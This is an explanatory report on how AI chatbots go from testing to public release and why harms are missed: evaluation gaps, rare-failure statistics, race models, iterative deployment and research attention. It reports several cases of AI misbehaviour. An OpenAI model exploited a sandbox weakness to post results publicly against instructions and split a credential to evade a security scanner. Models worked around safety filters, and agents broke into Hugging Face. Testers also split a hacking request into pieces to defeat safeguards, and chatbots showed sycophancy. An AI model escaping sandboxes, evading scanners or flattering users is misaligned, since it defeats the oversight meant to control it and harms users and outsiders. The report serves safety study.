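# Why safety problems are missed or mishandled when AI systems are released to the public

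## How an AI system goes from the laboratory to the public

Companies test AI chatbots before releasing them to the public, but some of the harm that chatbots do has become apparent only after release, once millions of people were using them. A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Explanations for why the tests miss some harm each concern a particular stage of a release, and they include gaps in the tests, commercial decisions around the launch, the large number of users, and how companies handle the first complaints.

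### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of release for ChatGPT. The company published it after withdrawing a sycophantic update in April 2025. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests.

Training starts from a base model, which can continue a piece of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Engineers first train it to imitate ideal replies written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) asked human trainers to rank alternative replies to the same message and used the rankings to build a second model that could score new replies automatically. By 2025 the company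 was combining many signals, including whether a reply was correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the chatbot behaves, so developers make a product choice about how much users' approval should count before any safety test begins.

Developers also usually keep updating a system after its first release. In the year after GPT-4o became the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, merged them into one candidate model and evaluated it.

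Pre-deployment evaluation covers any test of a model or system made before the public can use it. OpenAI runs the candidate model through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation, and experienced staff spend time talking to it, which they call a "vibe check". Safety tests follow. Some are blocking evaluations, which stop the release if the model fails. In May 2025 these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had tests for deception and for hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch in future. A problem can therefore reach the public even when a test for it exists, if failing that test does not block the release.

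Red teaming is the deliberate attempt by testers to make a system misbehave. OpenAI reserves it for its most capable models and for risky new product features, so a routine update may not get it. A system card is a developer's published report on the tests and safeguards of a release. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, describes one red-teaming effort in its *System Card* (2026) for a model it released on 1 September 2026. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the general-access version to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. When the testers stated their aim, the safeguards blocked them. When they split the job into innocent-looking pieces, they produced a working attack in four sessions, each time using a second, weaker model for the decisive steps. Even this careful work by specialists covered only a very small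 sample of what the public will type.

If the candidate passes, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies and patterns of use. These numbers measure approval, so a fault that users enjoy will not lower them. OpenAI then has to use judgement to decide whether to launch, because evaluation scores, A/B results and expert testers' impressions can disagree.

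After launch, the developer can monitor production traffic, the real conversations people have with the released system. Rare behaviour is more likely to appear as the number of conversations grows. When Anthropic monitored internal use of its new model before the public release, it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A test of 300 prompts resembling that internal work would have had at most a 3% chance of producing even one such case. To correct a fault, a company can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product supplies to the model with every conversation, or return to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did both in April 2025, and the full return took about 24 hours.

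### The model and the deployed system

People use a deployed system, which consists of the model together with its instructions, filters, memory, interface and monitoring. The same model can be safer in one system than in another. Anthropic's September 2026 release allows an unusually direct comparison, because Claude Fable 5.1, open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, open to vetted people and organisations, have identical weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). They differ only in their safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful use or behaviour. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public and restricted versions in the previous generation ran on the same underlying model, and the public version automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

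A few paragraphs of instructions greatly affected how well a model handled ordinary users in distress. Anthropic's policy experts wrote specifications for simulated users, including people talking about suicide or self-harm, and a Claude model played those users in long conversations. Graders then measured the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran the test twice, once with the model on its own and once with the model on claude.ai, its consumer site, under a near-final version of the site's system prompt.

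| Anthropic's test | Bare model, no system prompt | Claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Election integrity, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |
| Harmful single requests: harmless reply | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
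| Acceptable single requests on sensitive subjects: refused | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |

The gain is largest for suicide and self-harm, and it hardly shows in short tests. On single messages about the same subject, the model already gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time without the instructions. The short and long tests use different criteria, but a developer who ran only the short one would have had little reason to worry. The instructions had no measurable effect on election questions, and they caused a few needless refusals.

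The size of the effect is uncertain. The users were simulated, the margins of error are wide, and Anthropic revised the prompt before launch to address weaknesses its experts had noticed in the model. Both columns also leave out the real-time detectors and later investigations that Anthropic adds in production, so neither is an estimate of what happens to actual users.

Memory can make a chatbot more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 American college students a chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then put personal-advice scenarios to five models, with and without each student's history, and had another language model judge whether the replies suggested that the person asking had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the user like those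 many chatbots keep, increased overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For GPT 5.1, neither the profile nor the conversation history made a significant difference. OpenAI had said a few months earlier that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. That is compatible with these results, because the effect depends on the model. A test without user history cannot detect the effect.

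### Who keeps control after release

In a hosted product, such as the ChatGPT or Claude app, the developer runs the model on computers it controls and supplies the rest of the product. The developer can monitor traffic, change the model's instructions quickly, close an account or replace the model.

An application programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its replies. The developer still holds the weights, so it can filter requests, cut off a customer or retire the model. But the outside company writes the instructions, designs the interface and chooses the audience. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that many of the protections in a developer's own app may be missing when the model is used through an API, that safety explicitly becomes the outside company's job, and that little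 or no published research shows how widely or how well such companies do it. After seeing the bare model's results on self-harm, Anthropic encouraged companies that build on its API to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, but this is only advice. OpenAI's API traffic grew from 200 million tokens (word fragments) a minute in 2023 to 6 billion in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), and OpenAI later put it at more than 15 billion.

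With open weights, the developer publishes the model files for anyone to download. Meta's Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek models are examples. An organisation can run them in its own data centre. Before release, the developer can train the model to be cautious and attach a licence. Afterwards, it cannot see users' conversations, add a filter or recall the copies. It also cannot return users to an older version, as OpenAI did in one day in 2025.

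In all three forms, a developer has some choice about pace. One option is staged release, in which the developer opens the system to larger and larger groups, with checks between the steps.

### Misuse, error and slow harm

Releasing an AI system can lead to different kinds of harm, and some are easier to test for than others. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses the system to do damage, for instance by writing ransomware. Misuse is comparatively easy to turn into a blocking evaluation, one the system must pass before release, because a developer can list forbidden requests and count how many the system refuses.

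Harm also comes from the system's own errors, as when a user asks a question in good faith and gets a false legal citation or bad medical advice. Testing for these errors requires knowing the right answers. Training a model to be more cautious also makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched ChatGPT.

Other harm builds up through repeated use, sometimes without any single reply looking alarming. Jain and colleagues cite the case of a man who, over about 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. Researchers outside the companies have little data for studying interactions that long. In WildChat, a commonly used collection of real chatbot conversations, the average interaction is 2.5 turns per user.

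Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' occasional disclosures deal almost exclusively with malicious use and pass over profit-driven uses that may do as much damage. The complaint fits OpenAI's blocking tests of May 2025 fairly well, but it fits Anthropic's 2026 system card less well, since the card includes long conversations about self-harm and a review of how the model handles eating disorders. The categories also overlap. Anthropic's experts noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, in replies that otherwise discouraged it. This is a small error in a single reply, but tests with simulated users cannot establish how it would affect someone who comes back every night.

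### ChatGPT, from research preview to mass product

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible". OpenAI, founded in 2015, had never launched a consumer product before, according to CTV News. According to a later retrospective, seen only as an extract in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, managers told staff not to describe ChatGPT's release as a product launch, and some employees thought the chatbot was unfinished.

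OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. It also said that the separate filter around the model would miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. The company asked users to report problems, especially harmful replies that arose in ordinary use without any attempt to provoke them, and offered up to $500 in API credits in a feedback contest. It hoped to learn of "issues that we are not already aware of". Public use was therefore part of the testing, an approach OpenAI called iterative deployment. The company argued that lessons from earlier releases had made this one safer.

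There is a good case for that approach, since some faults appear only when people use a system for their own purposes. It works best while the system has few users, so that developers can learn from them before most people start using it. ChatGPT grew quickly. One million people signed up within about a week, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a report from the time. Willison noted Altman's figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI said the number passed 1 billion in August 2026 and had reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

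### Three claims about released systems

Critics say the safety problems of released systems are underappreciated, meaning that researchers, companies and the public give them less weight than their frequency and severity warrant. The claim is false if everyone concerned knows about the problems and they are merely hard to prevent.

Companies are also accused of managing safety problems poorly. Whether a company did so depends on what it knew, what it could reasonably have done and what it did. A harm that no feasible test would have caught is not evidence of poor management, but a slow response to the first reports of it might be.

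The remaining claim, that wide availability amplifies the harm, can mean two things. One is that if a fault affects a fixed share of users, the number of cases grows with the number of users, as it would for a product that went from one million people to 1.2 billion. The other, stronger claim is that opening a system to everyone might also raise the share affected, by bringing in more vulnerable users, more determined attackers and uses that no tester thought of. This second claim needs separate evidence.

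## Why wide access multiplies harm and why companies release early

How much harm a released system does on average depends on how many times people use it, how often it fails, and how often a failure leads to harm.

expected harms = uses × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm

Suppose people send a chatbot one billion messages, it gives a dangerously wrong answer to one message in 100,000, and one such answer in 100 leads to an injury. The expected result is 10,000 dangerous answers and 100 injuries. With ten billion messages, the expected number of injuries rises to 1,000, even though the risk per message is the same.

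*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model will produce one harmful output a day on average. This calculation counts harmful outputs and omits the third factor. A reply that explains how to write a fraudulent email harms nobody until someone sends the email, so harmful outputs can far outnumber the people harmed.

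### What a clean test can rule out

A developer can count how often its system is used, but it has to estimate the failure rate, and tests for a rare fault may find no failures. Surgeons had the same problem in the 1990s, when some reported keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication nobody has seen may still happen, and described a simple formula for calculating how common it could be.

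Suppose a system fails at a rate p and the tests are independent of one another. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, and the approximation is good once n exceeds about 30.

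A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion replies. To lower that upper bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day.

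The 300,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing further decisions on such bounds in order to be careful can backfire. For example, a system that passes 100 tests without a failure has an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, so it looks worse than a system known to fail 1% of the time, even if it is really much safer. The paper recommends starting with an estimate based on what is already known, such as the record of earlier versions, and adjusting it in light of the new tests.

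### Many attempts find rare weaknesses

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of exposing a weakness, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 attempts and 95% with 3,000. A small team of testers will therefore usually miss a weakness that a large public will almost certainly find.

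Angell and colleagues measured the effect directly. They gave five open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests, such as how to trick people into revealing their bank details, without using tricks to get around the models' training. They generated one reply to each request by always choosing the most likely next word, then generated 10,000 random replies to each. Another language model judged which replies were harmful.

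| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one reply | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add an average of one false alarm per request. The models are also small and ran without the filters that commercial chatbots use, so the percentages do not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The experiment does show that a refusal in a single test is weak evidence that the model will refuse the thousandth person who asks. The researchers also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording can be badly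 wrong for another.

Generating 10,000 replies to every test question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues instead sampled replies from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, which they made by altering the model's internal activity as it generated text. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 100 times likelier to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts for one-hundredth. The average of these weights estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model has and outside researchers usually lack.

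Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, dealt with the variety of queries. Each query has its own probability of drawing out a bad reply, so the chance of at least one bad reply across n queries becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few unusually dangerous queries can account for most of this total. The researchers found that the highest probability for any single query rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They measured the ten highest probabilities in a small test, fitted a line to them on a suitable scale, and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. In one set of trials, they used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to predict the highest probability among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

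That accuracy is useful to a developer judging whether a fault will appear after launch, but it depends on the test queries resembling real ones. In these trials, a language model wrote both the small and large query sets. The public writes differently, and ten extreme values are few to extrapolate from, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What the formulas leave out

In drug safety, an average risk over all patients can hide a much higher risk in one group, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains. The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a fault harms 1% of the people in a vulnerable group and nobody else, and the group makes up 1% of all users. The average rate is one in 10,000, but if the testers include nobody from the group, they won't see the harm however many tests they run.

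The assumption of independence also fails in long conversations, because each reply depends on everything before it. Thousands of replies to one user are therefore not separate draws from the same distribution. Similarly, 10,000 slight variations on one question are not 10,000 independent tests.

The developer also sends the same update to everyone. If each of a million users has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of meeting a harmful fault, about 1,000 of them will meet one. If instead each update has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault that affects every user, the average number harmed per update is still 1,000, but nearly every update harms nobody and the rare faulty one harms a million people. The relevant number of trials is then the number of updates, which is small. After five major updates without a serious fault (OpenAI made five to GPT-4o in its first year), the 95% upper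 bound on the chance of a serious fault in the next one is 45%. But a company running a hosted system can also correct a fault for everyone at once.

Finally, the failure rate changes after release. It rises as people share ways around the safeguards, and falls as developers fix the faults they learn about. Which effect is stronger depends on the company's monitoring, so it can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

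### Costs that fall on other people

A company deciding when to release a product weighs its own gains and losses, which can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that launching a month early would earn a company $50 million and cause $80 million of harm, of which the company would pay $10 million in damages. The company would come out $40 million ahead, but society as a whole would lose unless users got more than $30 million of benefit beyond what they paid. A company can therefore release too early even if no one there is careless or misjudges the risk.

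*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy where many industries can adopt a productive but possibly dangerous technology while society learns about the dangers over time. In the model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology inefficiently, partly because they bear only some of the harm from misuse. The best path for society is gradual, slow at first and faster later. A more productive technology can even call for slower adoption if its potential damage grows in proportion to its benefits. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that society can change course more easily before many industries depend on the technology, but companies have an incentive to move faster than is good for everyone. According to the same article, a tax combined with rules that keep the technology out of the riskiest industries worked better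 in the model than taxes alone, which did not produce the right speed.

The size of the gap for a chatbot has to be measured. Lawsuits and lost customers return some of the cost to the company. But a user who gets subtly bad advice may never find out, and the victim of a fraud planned with a chatbot was never a customer.

Companies also have information about their products that outsiders cannot see. Strauss and colleagues list users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the model, and the results of internal tests. Publishing this material could expose a company to legal claims, so those best placed to study the risks have a reason to underplay them. Medicines, cars and aircraft go through independent testing and mandatory disclosure, but in 2025 Strauss and colleagues found no equivalent in AI. This incentive does not prove that any particular company hid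 a danger. But if customers cannot tell a thoroughly tested chatbot from a hastily tested one, careful companies will win few customers through extra testing.

### A model of a race

Competition can make the problem worse. The best-known formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

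The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

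The simplest version has no team knowing anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other side of the balance, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an additional risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

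s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The paper also gives solutions of the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster from its formulas when μ = 2, which means that the most capable team possible gains twice as much advantage from its capability as it would from dropping all precautions.

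| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams can be less cautious when they know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. Having more teams can also reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability and winning depends heavily on capability, more teams make it more likely that a strong and therefore careful one wins.

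The model only partly fits consumer chatbots. Rival companies do sell similar products, testing does delay a launch, and companies can see from public rankings roughly how capable their rivals' products are. But no single company wins the whole market. ChatGPT, Claude and others share it, and their makers release new versions repeatedly, so a company that loses one launch can win the next. The model also leaves out customers who prefer a safer product, courts, and the option of withdrawing an AI after launch, each of which gives a real company some reason to be careful.

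In one respect the model is too optimistic about consumer products, because it assumes that the winning team loses its entire payoff, from 1 to 0, if it causes a disaster. A chatbot company may lose very little when its product gives someone harmful advice, so it could be less careful than the formula implies. The percentages in the table aren't estimates of how often harm actually occurs, and the paper contains no data on real companies.

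People who worked inside the companies have given direct evidence of commercial pressure. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future, much more powerful AI, left in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Six sources told Fortune that his team never received the share of computing power the company had promised. These accounts come from one side of a dispute and concern long-term research more than the testing of ChatGPT, but they are consistent with the incentive in the economic models.

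### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, presents the opposing view and gives three reasons for iterative deployment: real use improves the company's understanding of safety and misuse, gradual exposure gives society time to adapt, and people get the benefits of AI sooner. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument rests on a belief that AI will improve in a series of steps, with developers learning something from each step about the next. If progress came in one leap, experience with today's systems would be much less useful.

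OpenAI had already made part of this argument in *Our approach to AI safety*, where it said that real use had helped it write more precise rules, which target serious risks while still allowing the many beneficial uses. Developers can invent examples of harmful and beneficial uses in a laboratory, but they cannot know in advance which ones people will try with a chatbot.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes an economic case that faster adoption can be best if regulators learn which harms matter from real use. They would learn little by waiting, and adopting AI faster makes problems appear sooner so that society can react. The case is stronger when society can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his examples as the harm from misinformation,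 disruption to education, and whether AI will replace workers. All three depend on what millions of people do with the technology, so a laboratory test could hardly measure them. Delay also postpones any gain in productivity.

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that society should learn about risks as it goes, but they disagree about how fast adoption should be because they make different assumptions about how dangers are discovered and whether adoption can be reversed. Slow adoption is better if time and study reveal the danger or if a mistake is hard to undo, while faster adoption is better if only use reveals the danger and companies can withdraw the product. Chatbots fit neither case completely, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot withdraw open weights or undo an injury.

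Scale multiplies benefits as well as harms. If each use brings an average benefit b and an average harm h, the total effect of N uses is N × (b − h). Wide access makes this total larger without changing whether it is positive or negative. A billion conversations in which people mostly get useful help could do a great deal of good, even with thousands of serious failures. However, the formula adds together gains and losses that fall on different people, and many would not accept that a large number of slightly better emails makes up for a death. Still, a count of failures leaves out the benefits, and those who ask for delay ought to count what users would lose by it.

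OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of learning from use. OpenAI staff had begun using a model that could work alone on a problem for a very long time. In one task, they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The general instructions for the exercise said to submit results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment that was supposed to prevent outside access, then posted its work publicly. In another task, it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would not detect it.

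OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The account comes from OpenAI alone, but it is good evidence that use can reveal problems that tests miss. Because the users were a few closely observed employees, the evidence supports limited trials much more than a public launch.

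A small trial can also reveal rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including it and would contain about three cases on average. A public release that produced a billion conversations would contain about 100,000. A developer can therefore learn most of what there is to learn about such a fault early and from few cases, provided that someone recognises it in the records and that the trial users resemble later ones. Detecting harm that builds up over months requires a longer trial as well as a larger one. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans favours small experiments that reveal harm while society can still limit the damage.

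OpenAI's critics object more to who bears the risk and how much proof it takes to stop a release than to learning from use itself. Nolan reported several of their objections. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, said gradual release could still expose the public to dangerous behaviour before the developer had dealt with it. Robert Trager of Oxford University said iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always differ so little from the old ones. After a large jump in ability, lessons from the previous version are less useful.

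In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over the following months. In a 2025 statement, the company presented this approach as the product of an outdated belief in sudden progress. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the decision, replied that the staged release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He feared the company was setting up a burden of proof under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a launch.

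Nolan also noted that the statement did not mention staged deployment. But the statement does say that OpenAI may restrict future systems to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks become unacceptable. The two sides' stated positions are therefore fairly close. They differ over whether a company should start with restricted access and widen it as evidence of safety comes in, or start with open access and restrict it when evidence of danger appears.

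### Harm before public release

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, disputed the assumption above that danger begins at public launch. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing just before launch suits cars, toys and medicines, which mainly endanger the consumer. A very capable AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. Even if the company never releases it, someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or, while developers are training it or using it in their own work, it may pursue a goal they never intended.

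Korzekwa (2023) had made a similar case in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, adding that good behaviour in a test does not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. He cites an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped reproducing there, which hid the trait the researcher was trying to remove. When Korzekwa and METR wrote, harm from an unreleased model was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability, according to reports OpenAI and METR published the following month.

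Some harms do not depend on how many people use a model, because a single run can be enough to cause them. For most faults that ordinary users meet, such as flattery or bad medical advice, the number of users still matters most. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms and is probably necessary, but it wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before their own staff use a model widely, and to tell the public how they will decide whether to continue.

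## What researchers, companies and the public pay attention to

METR wants companies to test models earlier, while other researchers complain that too little attention goes to what happens after public release. Whether people underappreciate the problems of released systems depends on the group. The evidence for researchers is the papers they publish, for companies it is their safety policies and disclosures, and for the public it is mainly surveys.

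### Research on released systems

Strauss and colleagues measured researchers' attention by counting papers. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT.

Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy" to find work on safety and reliability, then used an OpenAI language model to check the matches. That left 1,178 papers, which a language model sorted into eight categories. The companies' papers clustered in testing and in alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend. Both categories mostly concern models before release. The researchers also used two language models to classify the testing papers. Only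 about 15% to 35% were classified as dealing in any depth with use after release, though many papers were left unclassified.

The study found that only 4% of companies' generative AI papers and 6% of universities' covered high-stakes uses and risks of released systems. These are shares of all their generative AI papers, not just the safety papers, and come from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts. The researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers and 217 of the universities' 3,578 matched the search. An appendix gives lower totals for company and university papers, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%.

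| Topic | Some of the search terms | University papers (per 1,000) | Company papers (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 53 (15) | 9 (6) |
| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing | 53 (15) | 8 (5) |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 (10) | 9 (6) |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual error | 28 (8) | 24 (16) |
| Influence on behaviour | sycophancy, addictive, persuasion | 16 (4) | 6 (4) |
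| Commercial uses | marketing, hiring | 16 (4) | 5 (3) |
| Disclosure and auditing | model cards, audits | 15 (4) | 7 (5) |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |

Relative to how much they published, companies paid less attention than universities to medicine and misinformation, but twice as much to accuracy. The two groups hardly differed on sycophancy, addiction and persuasion, because neither published much on these topics. According to Strauss and colleagues, none of these papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, although these are among the main safeguards in a deployed system.

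A low percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what percentage would be enough. Most papers on generative AI are about making it work better, so any one risk will get a small share. The study also reports what share of the papers on each topic counted as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Combining these percentages with the counts gives roughly 110 safety papers on the listed topics, or about a sixth of the safety papers in the sample. A sixth is still a minority, but it makes the neglect look less extreme than 4% does.

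Keyword searches miss relevant papers and count irrelevant ones. The published terms for medicine don't include "patient" or "diagnosis", and those for behaviour don't include "loneliness" or "suicide", so the search could miss a paper on a relevant harm. It could also count a paper that merely tested a model on financial news. An abstract may also leave out a risk that the paper discusses at length.

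The biggest gap in the count is company work that never becomes a research paper. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where a developer may describe tests of ordinary harm, such as Anthropic's long simulated conversations about suicide. Companies can also study users' conversations without publishing anything, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies revise their models in response to users' experience. The data also end a month before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. The count is therefore good evidence of what outsiders could read in early 2025, but much weaker evidence of what companies knew or worked on.

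Company research still matters to other researchers, who build on it. The five companies produced 30% of the generative AI papers in the adjusted sample but received 60% of the citations. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives, companies' control of the data, and a preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

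### Catastrophes and everyday harm

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found very few papers about catastrophes, which suggests that worry about catastrophes is not crowding out work on everyday harm. The preprint is mainly about how AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. To study this, Silva classified 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics had accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to screen each title and abstract, and a more detailed second pass confirmed 2,182 papers as safety research and 4,226 as ethics research.

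Three technical subfields made up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounted for 35%, red teaming for 19% and alignment training for 18%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about a catastrophic risk: 14 on deception and scheming by AI, 11 on tests for dangerous abilities, two on controlling untrustworthy AI and one on biological weapons.

That number probably understates how much researchers care about catastrophes. Silva gave each paper one main subfield, so a paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon could count only as red teaming. Researchers may also study the inside of a model because they fear losing control of a later one. And the sample leaves out company reports, where developers publish many of their tests for dangerous abilities. But whatever the researchers' reasons, most safety papers study the model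 itself, and very few use evidence from its users.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of the model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
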